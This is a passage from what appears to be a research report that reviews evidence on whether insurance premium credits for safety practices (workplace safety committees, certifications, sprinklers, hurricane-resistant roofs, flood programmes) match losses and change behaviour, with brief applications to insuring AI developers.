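Pennsylvania's safety committee credit is set by law, so it is a useful test of whether underwriters' discretion is the only reason credits match losses poorly. If discretion is the only reason, this credit should match losses better than discretionary ones do. PCRB's *Certified Safety Committee Program 2025 Analysis of Experience* (2026) applies the same method to that credit, again for 2006 to 2022.

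| Credit | Who decides | Average credit | Indicated by losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania schedule rating | The insurer | 24% | 1% credit |
| Pennsylvania safety committee | The state, from documents | 5% | 2% debit |
| Delaware workplace safety | Usually an independent inspector | 12% | 20% debit |

The safety committee credit came closest to the level that losses indicated, mainly because it is small. Employers with a certified committee had a loss ratio about 7% higher than that of other eligible employers after the credit, and in 2022 their losses indicated a 4% debit. Their policies were also much larger, with an average premium of $94,500 compared with $11,100 for all eligible policies, so they made up only 2% to 3% of policies but roughly 20% of premium.

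PCRB cautions that these firms did not necessarily pay too little, since insurers adjust premiums in other ways that its figures omit. For example, an insurer might give a smaller schedule credit to a firm that already has the committee credit. The same caution applies to DCRB's Delaware figures. Even so, neither paperwork nor inspection identified firms with fewer losses than their premiums predicted.

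### New York's 5% limit

Since January 2015, New York has allowed insurers to use schedule rating to adjust premiums by up to 5% in either direction. The state rating board's *Schedule Rating Program Report* (NYCIRB, 2022) covers policies from 2015 to 2020. The plan has seven categories, including safety devices, employees, management and safety organisation. Each is worth at most 2%, so an insurer needs at least three to reach the limit.

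Credits averaged 4.7%, so with a 5% limit, at least two-thirds of the credited premium must have received more than 4%. Debits averaged 4.5%. Both averages hardly varied with policy size, from employers paying under $5,000 to those paying over $1 million. As in Pennsylvania, insurers seem to decide whether a firm gets a credit or a debit and then apply most of what the plan allows.

Insurers adjusted 2.9% of eligible policies under the plan in 2015 and 14.9% in 2020. Credits outnumbered debits by about two to one and were worth 2.3 times as much, $214 million against $95 million. In Pennsylvania, the value of credits was almost six times that of debits. In New York, 44% of the adjusted policies for contractors carried a debit, compared with 22% for food and beverage manufacturers.

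NYCIRB does not report losses, so nobody can calculate an indicated credit from its figures. New York's low limit on credits keeps pricing errors small. If its credited firms deserved the same 1% as Pennsylvania's, their loss ratio would be only 4% higher than that of unadjusted firms, compared with 30% in Pennsylvania. But a 5% credit is too small to pay for an expensive precaution.

### Credits as competitive discounts

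Schedule rating spread in the United States as insurers gained more freedom over prices. Before the 1980s, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Workers' Compensation System* (2000), workers' compensation insurers had to charge the rates that bureaus filed for them. They could compete only through service and dividends paid to customers afterwards. States then began to let insurers set their own rates, and during the 1990s the number of states with schedule rating rose from 24 to 34. Competition made insurance so cheap that many large employers stopped funding their own claims. By the end of the decade, insurers were spending an estimated $1.20 or more on claims and expenses for every dollar of premium.

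Discounts on workers' compensation premiums rose and fell much faster than workplace safety plausibly could. Rosen (2015), in *Workers Compensation*, tracked them for the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), which calculates loss costs for most states. Discounts lowered premiums by 7.1% in 1991 and by 23.2% in 1999. By 2004 they had disappeared, and insurers were charging 2.1% more than NCCI's benchmark. From 1991 to 2012, the frequency of claims involving lost work time fell by 57%.

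Rosen's series combines schedule credits with dividends and with insurers' departures from the bureau's rates, so it does not show how much of the swing came from schedule rating. NCCI still groups schedule rating with rate departures when it breaks down changes in premium, as in Eddinger's *State of the Line* (2026). In Pennsylvania, which has its own bureau, the average credit by contrast stayed between 23% and 27% every year from 2006 to 2021, which looks more like a standing discount than a response to the market.

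Pennsylvania intended its schedule rating plan partly for pricing. A 1993 law made experience rating the only way to adjust an employer's premium in advance for its measured "loss producing characteristics". PCRB then added schedule rating to give insurers flexibility in pricing experience-rated employers, and it still describes schedule rating as a core pricing tool. For those employers, the state approves an insurer's own schedule plan only if the adjustments do not rely on measured loss-producing characteristics. That restriction makes it less surprising that credits predict losses poorly. The Delaware Administrative Code goes further by protecting "competitive" credits.

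Cheap insurance benefits employers only if the insurer can pay its claims. Claims Journal (2010) reports that a RAND study of California identified six factors behind insurer insolvencies and market volatility over the previous 15 years, including pricing below expected costs. The study did not single out schedule credits, and its lead author, Lloyd Dixon, did not recommend that the state regulate rates again.

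### How regulators have responded

Michigan's insurance regulator found during audits that some insurers were giving credits and debits without documentation or justification. When it asked for the files on sample customers, some insurers could not produce any. It also found plans that allowed adjustments of 40% or 50% in either direction without supporting statistics. The Michigan Office of Financial and Insurance Services' *Schedule Rating Plans in Property and Casualty Programs* (2000) said the regulator encouraged price competition but was concerned about insurers' solvency and unfair discrimination between customers.

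The bulletin gave insurers three months to comply. For each customer, they had to score every characteristic in the plan, justify each score by citing the business's practices or conditions, and keep the record for five years. With enough claims, an insurer could use these scores to calculate a separate indicated credit for each practice. An insurer of AI developers could keep the same kind of record from its first policy, although it would have far fewer customers and claims to learn from.

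Michigan required credible loss statistics only for plans that allowed adjustments above 25%. A plan with Pennsylvania's limit would not have needed them, even if its average credit were 24 times what losses justified. For commercial insurance, the New Jersey Administrative Code instead requires an inspection of the property before an insurer can change the premium. The insurer must keep supporting evidence, such as inspection reports, photographs and claims history, and give it to the state within 10 days of a written request.

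## Field studies of workers' compensation incentives

Researchers test whether a credit or debit changes what firms do by comparing how claims change after it takes effect at firms it covers and at similar firms it doesn't. If the injury rate falls from 10 to 7 per 100 workers at firms with the incentive and from 10 to 8 at the others, the rate at firms with the incentive ends up 12.5% lower than at the others, because 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875.

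Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes trends that both groups share, such as automation, and any lasting difference between them. It gives a wrong estimate if something else changes at the same time at the firms with the incentive. For example, a new safety manager might apply for a credit and also repair the machines, and researchers would wrongly attribute the repairs to the credit.

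Most of these studies count claims rather than injuries. An employer can lower its claims by preventing injuries, but also by discouraging or hiding claims, known as claim suppression, which makes the workplace look safer than it is. A milder practice is to bring an injured employee back the next day on light duties, so that the injury never counts as lost work time. This may be good for the employee, but it does not make the workplace safer.

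### When California employers get a claims-based premium

WCIRB, California's rating bureau, used the state's payroll and claims records to test whether experience rating makes employers safer. Its study, *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), compared 5,309 employers that had just received their first experience modification with 2,644 that remained slightly too small for one. In the first year, claim frequency (claims relative to payroll) fell 17% more at the newly rated employers. The gap was about the same two years later.

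That estimate is very imprecise because most employers of this size have no claims. Over the four years studied, 56% of the newly rated employers and 72% of the unrated ones had none. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a 41% greater fall to a 17% greater rise, so the result is not statistically significant. WCIRB (2023) left this out when it announced the 17% estimate. The gap also opened unexpectedly, with claim frequency in the fitted model rising by about 20% at the unrated employers in the first year and barely changing at the newly rated ones. By the third year, it had fallen by about a fifth at the newly rated employers and by 4% at the others.

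The same study includes a second, much larger comparison, between 14,757 employers whose modification rose from below 1 to above 1, turning a credit into a debit, and 226,177 other rated employers. The average increase was 34 percentage points, or $34,000 a year on a manual premium of $100,000. Claim frequency at these employers then fell 3% more than at the others in the first year and 8% more by the third. Both differences are statistically significant.

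Some of these employers would have improved anyway, since a modification usually jumps after an unusually bad year and a more normal year tends to follow. To limit this problem, Zhang and colleagues measured changes from the most recent policy year, which the rating formula ignores. By then, most of the bad luck had passed. But employers with a new debit still had about 29% more claims relative to payroll than the others that year, so part of the later fall may have been a return to normal.

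The formula also gave both groups the same reason to prevent the next claim. The first group differed in having had a large and recent price increase, so the comparison shows how employers react to such an increase rather than what experience rating achieves overall. Small employers hardly reacted, with a 2% greater fall in claims on average over the three years, while medium-sized ones had an 8% greater fall. Construction firms reacted most, with a 15% greater fall by the third year, but they had other reasons besides their premium to reduce claims. In California, a modification of 1.25 or more can lead to a state safety inspection and prevent a contractor from bidding for some projects.

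### Fewer injuries or fewer claims

A small employer can save a lot by keeping one minor injury off its record. Neuhauser (2012), a researcher at Berkeley, describes an employer just large enough for experience rating. One claim of $3,700 raises its premium by $12,000 over three years, so the employer is $8,300 better off if it quietly pays the bill itself. It would also be better off spending up to $12,000 to prevent the injury, but it would have to spend that money before knowing whether the injury would have happened, whereas it can decide to hide a claim after the injury.

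Neuhauser estimated that extending experience rating to smaller employers would cut their injuries and costs by 8% to 16%, and called this an effect on safety rather than on reporting. Zhang and colleagues did not examine suppression in depth, but argued that claims for lost wages are harder to suppress than claims for medical care alone. In their credit-to-debit comparison, lost-wage claims fell 11% more by the third year, compared with 8% for all claims. Assigning injured workers to light duties cannot explain the whole result, because it turns lost-wage claims into medical ones without changing the total. Unreported injuries could still explain some of it.

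The evidence of claims management is stronger in Ontario, where the public insurer used to adjust premiums through rebates and surcharges at the end of each year. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (2016) describes research from 2012 on firms that stood to gain or lose more under this system. These firms had fewer lost-time claims but more claims without lost time. More of their claims were denied, and more reopened after the firm was no longer financially responsible for them. This pattern is consistent with firms working hard to keep costs off their accounts, rather than with safety improvements such as better machine guards.

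In 2004 Ontario substantially strengthened experience rating for all firms. Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, examined 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007 and found lower rates of total claims, lost-time claims, claims without lost time and permanent impairments after the change. Total claims fell, so employers were not simply moving injuries from one category to another. But because the change applied to every firm, the study had no comparison group, and the declines were in line with longer-running trends. Some outcomes responded only in some periods, which led the researchers to suspect that firms were concentrating on claims and costs.

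The timing of the reward seems to matter too. The Institute for Work & Health also reports a comparison of 13,000 organisations in Ontario with 6,600 in British Columbia, where the insurer adjusts premiums gradually based on several years of claims. Ontario's quick rebates and surcharges had a larger and faster effect on claims, while British Columbia's smaller adjustments had a more lasting one. Emile Tompa, who led the study, noted that a gradual system gives employers less reason to manage claims aggressively for one good year. It also makes them wait longer to recover the cost of an expensive safety improvement.

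The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating* summarises a study that found under-claiming of work injuries to be common in British Columbia. A gradual system therefore does not guarantee an honest record. Some workers may not have claimed for reasons unrelated to their employer's premium, so the finding does not show how much experience rating contributed.

Reviews of the older literature are only mildly encouraging. In *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007), Tompa and colleagues found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, and strong evidence that citations and penalties reduce injuries at the firms that receive them. Mansfield, MacEachen and colleagues were more sceptical in *A critical review of literature on experience rating in workers' compensation systems* (2012). They found that many statistical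 studies drew large conclusions from proxy measures and relied on a simplified picture of how people behave. For example, earlier researchers often could not see a firm's actual experience modification, so they used firm size as a proxy and assumed that larger firms had stronger incentives, although larger firms differ in many other ways.

### Safety committees in Pennsylvania

A credit for a practice gives an employer no direct reason to hide claims, because the discount depends on what an inspector or official can verify. But it does give the employer a reason to adopt the practice only on paper. By 2005, more than 6,100 Pennsylvania businesses had a certified safety committee, and employers had saved almost $200 million through the 5% discount. Claims Journal quoted Governor Ed Rendell that year as saying that employers with these committees "report fewer accidents and injuries".

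In *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, Liu, Burns and colleagues (2010) tested whether the committees affected injury rates. They combined state employment records, workers' compensation claims and audits of the committees, and matched each participating firm with nonparticipants that had been about as likely to join. Injury rates fell no faster at firms with certified committees than at firms without them, according to *Safety committees see mixed success*, a Safety+Health news report on the study.

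Liu and colleagues also found that larger firms and firms with higher injury rates were more likely to join. A percentage credit makes this likely because a monthly meeting costs about the same in a dangerous business as in a safe one, but 5% of the premium is worth much more to the dangerous one. Attracting firms with more injuries is the opposite of the usual selection effect. It may help explain why PCRB's later figures showed that participants deserved a small debit, although experience rating should already have accounted for most of the difference in injuries.

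### A certificate for the whole safety system

A committee is one part of a safety management system, the set of routines by which a firm finds hazards, trains its staff, investigates accidents and checks that it is doing all this. McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues (2018), in *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*, suggest that this may be why Pennsylvania's committees had so little effect. Their study evaluates Alberta's Certificate of Recognition, which covers the whole system. To earn it, an employer of ordinary size must hire an external auditor and score at least 80% on the audit. The certificate lasts three years, with internal audits in the second and third years.

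Firms certified through an audit of their safety practices can receive a refund of up to 20% of their premium, but only if their claim costs also fall below a target. By 2016, certified firms employed 47% of Alberta's workforce, and the province expected to refund more than $72 million that year.

The researchers matched 14,377 certified firms with 11,338 uncertified firms of similar size in the same kind of industry, then compared how their injury rates changed. From 2001 to 2015, certification was associated with a 14% greater fall in injuries that caused lost work time. It was associated with a 3% greater fall in all disabling injuries, which also include those that led only to modified duties.

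| Change at certified firms relative to similar uncertified firms | 2001–2005 | 2006–2010 | 2011–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries with lost time | −12% | −12% | −21% |
| Injuries with modified duties only | +47% | +28% | −2% |
| All disabling injuries | +4% | −2% | −13% |

In the first five years, certified firms had fewer lost-time injuries but no fewer disabling injuries. They seem mainly to have given more injured employees modified work, which also lowered the claim costs on which their refund depended. In the last five years, lost-time injuries fell without a rise in modified work. The 13% reduction in all disabling injuries in those years is much better evidence of prevention than the 14% headline figure.

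Without matching, certified firms had a 21% greater fall in lost-time injuries. Comparing similar firms reduced that difference by a third. But the researchers could match firms only on recorded characteristics, which did not include earlier safety practices or history of inspections and penalties. McLeod and colleagues conclude that the audit is good at identifying firms with a lower risk of injury, but warn against assuming that certification caused the reductions. Some firms may already have been improving their safety when they applied for the certificate.

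The quality of the audit seems to matter. Employers with up to ten workers could assess themselves and have the certifying organisation review the result. Almost half of these self-assessments scored 100%, and neither the certificate nor the score was clearly related to injuries. Among firms that took the regular audit, those with lower scores had more injuries. Small firms also have less money and expertise to build a safety system, so self-assessment may not be the only reason for their poor results. Results also varied by certifying organisation. The manufacturing association's audit was associated with 31% fewer lost-time injuries in manufacturing, while the energy industry's audit had no detectable effect in any sector.

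British Columbia offers a simpler reward, a 10% premium rebate for a certified safety system and another 10% for a certified return-to-work programme (McLeod, *Evaluating OHS prevention programs*, 2014). The second certificate did not shorten the time injured employees spent off work, according to *Return to Work COR certification in BC* (Partnership for Work, Health and Safety, 2020). The insurer had doubled the rebate for no visible further benefit, which is a reason for caution about adding credits for related practices.

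The safety certificate did better. *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (Institute for Work & Health, 2019) reports that lost-time injuries fell 12% to 14% more at certified firms in the two provinces, with no such effect on injuries without lost time. On that evidence alone, British Columbia's firms could also have been managing their claims. But an earlier study of the province, summarised by McLeod and colleagues, found that serious injuries were 14% to 17% lower at certified firms from 2009 to 2012, compared with 10% to 16% for all disabilities and deaths. Employers would find it hard to hide a serious injury or deal with it through a day of light duties.

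British Columbia's construction audits also give the best indication of which practices matter. The Institute for Work & Health reports that six of the audit's 14 elements accounted for most of the difference in injury rates between high-scoring and low-scoring firms, most notably incident investigation and reporting, and hazard assessment and control. This suggests that an insurer should give these elements more weight than the rest of the audit, though it does not prove that either practice prevents injuries, since well-run firms probably do both and may have fewer injuries for other reasons.

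Results by industry are less consistent. In oil and gas and in forestry, injuries fell more at certified firms than at uncertified ones in British Columbia, but not in Alberta. In transport, the certificate seemed to help in Alberta but not in British Columbia. McLeod and colleagues point out that some uncertified oil and gas firms in Alberta may have held an international safety certificate instead, which would hide any benefit of the provincial one.

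### Paying only for new practices

Since November 2019, firms in Ontario's Health and Safety Excellence programme have been able to choose up to five topics a year, from first aid to contractor management, and earn a premium rebate for each one they complete. A validator reviews the evidence. To avoid paying firms for what they already do, the programme counts an existing practice only if the firm improves it significantly.

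*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) followed 1,680 participating firms for up to four years. It paired each with a firm that never enrolled, matching them on size, industry, whether they had earlier lost-time claims and whether they had taken part in an older safety programme. Over the whole period, the programme had no statistically significant effect on lost-time claims. Excluding COVID-19 claims, the firms that joined first had 9% fewer claims than expected, and those that joined in the second year had 11% fewer. This exclusion is reasonable for judging the programme's ordinary safety measures, because the programme was not designed for a pandemic.

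Manufacturers did best, with 19% fewer claims unrelated to COVID-19. Construction firms had no significant reduction, and healthcare firms had none at all. By the fourth year, participating healthcare firms had 41% more lost-time claims than their counterparts when COVID-19 cases were included. The researchers think manufacturers may benefit from stable workplaces and greater resources. They caution that participating firms may have cared more about safety from the start, and that some may have learned to handle claims in ways that kept them out of the lost-time category.

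Sharpe, Peck and colleagues (2026) interviewed people at 71 participating firms for *Exploring the implementation of a new voluntary occupational health and safety program* and found that new practices were difficult to verify. One firm submitted identical evidence under two account numbers, and one validator approved it while another asked for more. Some participants spent more time preparing submissions than improving safety. Validators were supposed to confirm that each practice was "living and breathing" in the workplace, but they did not agree on what that meant.

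Because the rule barred credit for old practices, large firms with mature safety systems had little left to add, and some found the rebate too small to justify the work. A manager at a large healthcare firm also complained that participants could complete five topics one year, move on to five more and never check whether the first five still worked. Delaware addresses that weakness with annual inspections, but it also rewards firms for practices they would have kept up without a credit. An insurer has to choose how much of each problem to accept, and an insurer of AI developers would face the same choice with safeguards that need constant upkeep.

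### Certification without a premium credit

Firms also seek safety certification when it earns them no premium credit, as with OHSAS 18001. This international standard, since replaced by ISO 45001, required companies to have specified safety procedures. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, linked certification records from 1995 to 2016 with workplace-level injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. BSI, which sells such certificates, reports in *Prioritizing people* that the study included roughly 300 certified workplaces.

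Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. The researchers also matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, compared their changes over time, and estimated that certification reduced the total number of cases by 20%.

Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work fell by 24%, so the American result is harder to explain as a shift from lost time to lighter work than the result from Alberta's early years, when certified firms had many more injuries with modified duties. The data come from employers' reports to the government rather than from insurance claims, though employers may still leave injuries out. As in Canada, matching cannot rule out that managers sought certification as part of a wider effort that would have made the workplace safer anyway.

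The same standard has had smaller effects in other countries. Sivaraj and colleagues cite reductions of 1.5% in Spain and 15% in Denmark, though the studies measured different kinds of injury with different methods. An insurer that based its credit on the American figure alone could easily make the credit too large.

### Did the credit persuade anyone?

Larger rewards were not associated with larger effects across these programmes, although the programmes differ in too many ways for a fair test. Such an association might be expected if credits were the main reason for adopting safer practices.

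| Programme | Financial reward | Another reason to take part | Injuries compared with similar firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania safety committees | 5% discount | None identified in the study | No greater fall |
| Certificate of Recognition, British Columbia and Alberta | 10% rebate in British Columbia, refund of up to 20% in Alberta | Access to or preference for some contracts | 12–14% greater fall with lost time |
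| Ontario excellence programme | Rebate for each new topic | Public recognition, help with bids | 9–11% greater fall with lost time, excluding COVID-19 |
| OHSAS 18001 in the United States | No premium credit | Demand from corporate buyers | 20% greater fall in all cases |

The certificate with the largest estimated effect carried no premium credit. In Alberta, major construction and oil companies require contractors to hold a Certificate of Recognition before they can bid. A contractor that would lose half its work without the certificate would get certified even without a refund.

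The rebates may still have persuaded some firms. One theme in Sharpe and colleagues' interviews was that financial incentives helped motivate company leaders. A human resources manager at a medium-sized manufacturer described the appeal of putting everything in order and getting rewarded for it. But The Safety Mag's *Five years of data shows Ontario safety program is cutting injuries* (2026) reports that the programme reaches only 5% to 10% of Ontario businesses, after more than $102 million in rebates. Most firms have evidently not found the money and other benefits worth the effort.

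None of the studies of practice-based credits compared similar firms offered credits of different sizes, so none can separate the credit's effect from the effects of the advice, the audit or the chance to win contracts. McLeod and colleagues suggest future research on how different rebates affect participation and injuries.

The credit an insurer can afford depends heavily on how many of the credited firms would have adopted the practice anyway. At the 70% loss ratio used earlier, a practice that cuts all insured losses by 14% justifies a credit of up to 9.8%. If half of the credited firms would have adopted the practice without the credit, the credit produces only half of the savings and can pay for itself only at 4.9% or less. An insurer could measure that share by offering randomly chosen groups of similar customers different credits for the same audited practice, such as 0%, 5% and 10%,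 and counting how many in each group adopt it.

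## Claims data on protected buildings

Buildings are the most favourable case for safety credits because engineers understand how a sprinkler or a reinforced roof limits damage, and an inspector can check whether it is there. Insurers of AI have a much harder job because, as CSIS points out, they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the risk controls that customers describe exist.

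Claims data show that some of these devices reduce losses substantially. There is much less evidence that insurance discounts cause owners to install them.

### Sprinklers

A sprinkler head opens when heat breaks a small glass bulb or melts a metal link, so only the heads near the fire release water. NFPA Journal (2022), the magazine of the National Fire Protection Association, gives figures for American fires from 2015 to 2019. Sprinklers operated in 92% of the fires large enough to set them off, and controlled 96% of the fires in which they operated. They therefore controlled about 88% of the fires large enough to set them off (0.92 × 0.96). A single head was enough in 77% of the fires in which sprinklers operated.

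*U.S. Experience With Sprinklers* (Hall, 2011) found almost the same rates for 2005 to 2009. Its figures leave out buildings under construction and those with no sprinklers in the area of the fire. If a warehouse's new extension had no sprinklers and burned down, the fire would not count as a sprinkler failure, but the insurer would still have to pay for it.

Faulty equipment is rarely the reason sprinklers fail to operate. According to NFPA (2017), someone had shut off the system in 59% of these cases, someone intervened manually in 17%, and the owner had neglected maintenance in 10%. Damaged components accounted for 7%. When sprinklers operated but did not control the fire, usually the water did not reach it or there was too little water.

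In the 2017 figures, sprinklers failed to operate in 8% of fires and operated ineffectively in another 4%. Keeping every system switched on would have cut that 12% failure rate by nearly five percentage points. A credit for having sprinklers therefore partly rewards what the owner's staff do after the inspection.

NFPA's *U.S. Experience With Sprinklers* (2005) reported that sprinklers reduce the average property loss per fire by one-half to two-thirds. A cruder comparison shows much less benefit. From 2015 to 2019, buildings with sprinklers had 10% of structure fires and 9% of the property damage, so their average fire cost only about a tenth less than a fire elsewhere. A likely explanation is that sprinklers are most common in large, valuable buildings, where a fire has more to destroy. This selection effect would make the comparison understate the benefit. The benefit is clearer for deaths,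 only 1% of which occurred in buildings with sprinklers.

### Grading the system and inspecting the site

Sprinklers earn a building the lower rate only if the system meets the required standards. ISO, the main rating organisation for American commercial property, sends surveyors to compare the system with NFPA's standards for installation and maintenance. They check whether the sprinklers cover the whole building, whether the water supply is adequate, and whether the owner tests the system. The building's contents also matter, because the same sprinklers may no longer be able to control a fire if a tenant replaces crates of bottled water with foam mattresses.

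Some insurers build their business around engineering. FM, an American mutual insurer formerly called FM Global, traces its origins to 1835, when the mill owner Zachariah Allen could not get a lower premium for his fire precautions and founded an insurance company with other manufacturers. FM's engineers visit customers' sites, estimate how large a loss each hazard could cause and recommend improvements. The company also publishes engineering standards, tests fire-protection products and gives customers red tags to hang on any sprinkler valve they shut, as a reminder to reopen it.

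Insurers call a site that meets such standards a "highly protected risk". The engineer's assessment can affect the premium, the deductible and whether the insurer offers cover at all, so it matters more than a fixed credit would.

An engineering-led insurer can compare losses at sites that followed its recommendations with losses at sites that did not. But the sites that followed them may also have newer buildings, more money and better managers, and companies that dislike inspections can buy insurance elsewhere. Comparing the same sites before and after an improvement would be more convincing, but serious fires are so rare at any one site that the comparison would take thousands of sites and many years.

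### Alabama houses after Hurricane Sally

The best-measured evidence on storm damage comes from houses rather than businesses. The Insurance Institute for Business and Home Safety (IBHS), an insurance industry research body, developed a voluntary building standard called FORTIFIED. Its Roof level requires stronger fasteners, a sealed roof deck and more secure roof edges. Gold, the highest level, also requires protection for doors and windows and connections that tie the roof, walls and foundation together. A trained evaluator inspects the house, and IBHS checks the evaluator's information before awarding the designation.

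Hurricane Sally, which hit Alabama in September 2020 with sustained winds of 105 mph, was the first hurricane to strike a large number of FORTIFIED houses. University of Alabama researchers analysed policies and claims from 86 insurers for the Alabama Department of Insurance's *Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally* (2025). About 26% of conventional houses had a claim, compared with 12% of FORTIFIED Roof houses and 8% of FORTIFIED Gold houses.

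The researchers then excluded claims caused by falling trees, which were almost half of the total, because the standard is not designed to protect against them. They also compared each FORTIFIED house with the nearest conventional house within a quarter of a mile, so that both had faced similar wind and rain. Without this step, the comparison would have been unfair to the Gold houses, which were closer to the coast and faced stronger gusts.

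Some local building codes have nearly the same requirements as FORTIFIED, but local officials inspect the work. The researchers made the same comparison between houses built or reroofed under these codes and neighbouring houses.

| Type of house | Houses with a claim | Nearest conventional houses with a claim | Reduction in claim frequency | Change in average claim relative to house value | Reduction in loss ratio |
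|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTIFIED Roof | 5% | 18% | 73% | −15% | 72% |
| FORTIFIED Gold | 6% | 24% | 76% | −24% | 67% |
| Similar roof code, no designation | 12% | 18% | 34% | +19% | 7% |
| Similar Gold code, no designation | 6% | 17% | 66% | −44% | 71% |

The loss ratios already reflect the discounts. Alabama requires insurers to take 20% to 50% off the wind part of the premium for FORTIFIED houses, depending on the level and the age of the roof. Even after the discount, FORTIFIED houses had much lower loss ratios than their neighbours. In Pennsylvania, however, employers with a schedule credit had higher loss ratios than those without one.

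The results from Sally alone do not justify a 72% credit, because a premium also has to cover calm years and more violent hurricanes. Laboratory tests and computer models predict that FORTIFIED construction reduces wind losses by 20% to 50%, which is close to the range of the discounts.

The matching also did not account for roof age. The oldest FORTIFIED houses were only about ten years old when Sally struck, and many of their neighbours probably had older roofs. News4JAX's *A study says asphalt shingles won't protect against hurricane winds* (2025) reports testimony to Florida legislators that asphalt shingles more than ten years old will not survive 100 mph winds. Part of the 73% reduction may therefore come from having a new roof of any kind.

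The houses built or reroofed under local codes also had fairly new roofs, so they provide a partial check on whether roof age explains the FORTIFIED advantage. Their neighbours had claims at the same 18% rate as the neighbours of FORTIFIED Roof houses. The code-built and reroofed houses had a claim frequency 34% lower than their neighbours', less than half the reduction for FORTIFIED Roof houses. Roof age is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

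The researchers think the difference in inspections is the likely reason. FORTIFIED evaluators must verify every part of the standard, while a local official on an ordinary inspection schedule may not see every detail. Once shingles cover the roof deck, nobody can easily check the nails or the sealed seams underneath. Owners who sought a designation may also have maintained their houses better. At the Gold level, houses without a designation did about as well as those with one, but that result rests on only 27 claims from 460 houses.

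The organisations behind the study had an interest in a favourable result. The Alabama Department of Insurance runs a grant programme for FORTIFIED roofs, and IBHS provided data and technical support. The state's insurance commissioner writes in the foreword that he wanted to "shout the good news from the rooftops". But FORTIFIED houses had far fewer claims in every version of the analysis, and outside academics reviewed earlier drafts.

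### Florida's wind-mitigation credits

Florida based its discounts on engineering estimates. In a study for the state, the engineering company Applied Research Associates (2002) examined how much wind-resistant features reduced hurricane losses in single-family houses. According to a history of the discounts in papers from a 2025 Florida Senate meeting, the state insurance regulator issued a rule in December 2006 requiring insurers to offer higher discounts by March 2007. Insurers also had to send customers a list of the discounts with the exact dollar savings.

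Insurers' finances then deteriorated. PropertyCasualty360 (2010) reported that a state committee found this "particularly disconcerting" because there had been no hurricane losses for four seasons. The final report recommended interim measures to prevent further deterioration, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Report On Windstorm Mitigation Credit* (2010).

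The committee's surprise was partly misplaced. A discount for hurricane protection reduces premiums every year but reduces claims only when a hurricane comes, so even an accurate discount lowers profits in calm years. An insurer can avoid the shortfall by raising base rates to fund the discounts, as Delaware does for its workplace safety credit. Poor results over four calm seasons suggest that Florida's insurers had not raised their base rates enough, not that the discounts were too large for houses that actually had the features.

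Many houses did not have the protective features for which their owners received insurance discounts. Citizens Property Insurance, Florida's state-run insurer, suspected that some customers were receiving undeserved discounts and began reinspecting their houses.

| Source | Houses inspected | Results | Net increase in premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radey Law's *Citizens Provides Reinspection Results* (2010) | 1,500 | Premium too low for 64%, too high for 12% | $793,000, or about $530 per house |
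| Insurance Journal (2011) | over 32,000 | 60% lost discounts, 8% gained them | $15.5 million, or $476 per house |
| Insurance Journal (2012) | over 247,000 | Premium rose for 74% | $154 million, or about $620 per house |

In the first 1,500 inspections, the records were wrong at least 40% of the time for each of four important features: roof covering, roof deck attachment, roof-to-wall connections, and window and door protection. An inspector can photograph most of these.

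More than five times as many of these homeowners were paying too little as were paying too much. Honest mistakes would have been more evenly divided, unless Citizens mainly inspected houses with large discounts. Homeowners choose the inspectors who complete the forms, so inspectors have a reason to please customers who want lower premiums.

Some of the withdrawn discounts may have been deserved. Citizens had removed some because its inspector could not get proper access to the attic. After complaints, it promised a free second inspection to these customers and to anyone else who disputed the findings, Claims Journal reported in 2012. Critics accused Citizens of using the programme to raise premiums. Its inspections were not neutral either, because the insurer earns more when its inspector finds a feature missing.

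Wrongly granted credits also discourage improvements, because an owner who already gets the discount for metal roof straps without having any won't lower their premium by installing them.

Florida has since updated both the estimates and the inspections. In 2008 the regulator commissioned a study based on damage and losses from the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005. State law now requires a review of the discounts every five years, and the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation used a June 2024 study to revise the inspection form. The new form replaced the January 2012 version in April 2026. Citizens Property Insurance can order an independent inspection to check any form it receives.

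An inspection can still go out of date. Citizens Property Insurance's *Uniform Mitigation Verification Inspection Form Changes* (2026) says the insurer continues to accept the old form if the inspection took place in the five years before April 2026 and nobody has altered the building. A shingle roof that was seven years old at the inspection could now be twelve. Alabama allows for ageing by reducing its standard discount for a FORTIFIED Roof from 35% to 20% after five years.

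### Flood discounts for whole communities

The US government's National Flood Insurance Program gives discounts based on a town's actions rather than a homeowner's. Under its Community Rating System, which dates from 1990, towns earn points for approved activities, and their residents receive discounts of 5% to 45%. *The Distributional Impact of FEMA's Community Rating System* describes the system as an incentive programme intended to reduce flood damage, increase insurance coverage and improve the management of flood-prone land. By April 2023, 1,504 communities had earned a discount.

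GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concluded in *Flood Insurance* (2023) that these discounts are "not actuarially justified". Only four of the 19 eligible activities reduce potential damage to currently insured buildings: planning, moving buildings out of the floodplain, protecting buildings and maintaining drainage. The other 15 include public information, mapping and flood warnings. FEMA, which runs the programme, told GAO that the system makes communities more resilient in the future but does little to reduce losses on properties insured now.

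GAO considers the other activities valuable but thinks premium discounts are the wrong way to reward them. A map that discourages building on a floodplain may prevent damage in 2040, but it does not lower expected claims on this year's policies. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that publishes useful safety research should get a credit for it only if the research also makes the developer's own systems safer during the policy term.

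A uniform discount across a town also does not reflect differences in risk between houses. Suppose a town helps some residents raise their houses above flood level. A resident with a raised house pays a lower premium because of its height, and also gets the community discount. A neighbour whose house is still at ground level gets the same percentage off, although the programme has done nothing to protect it.

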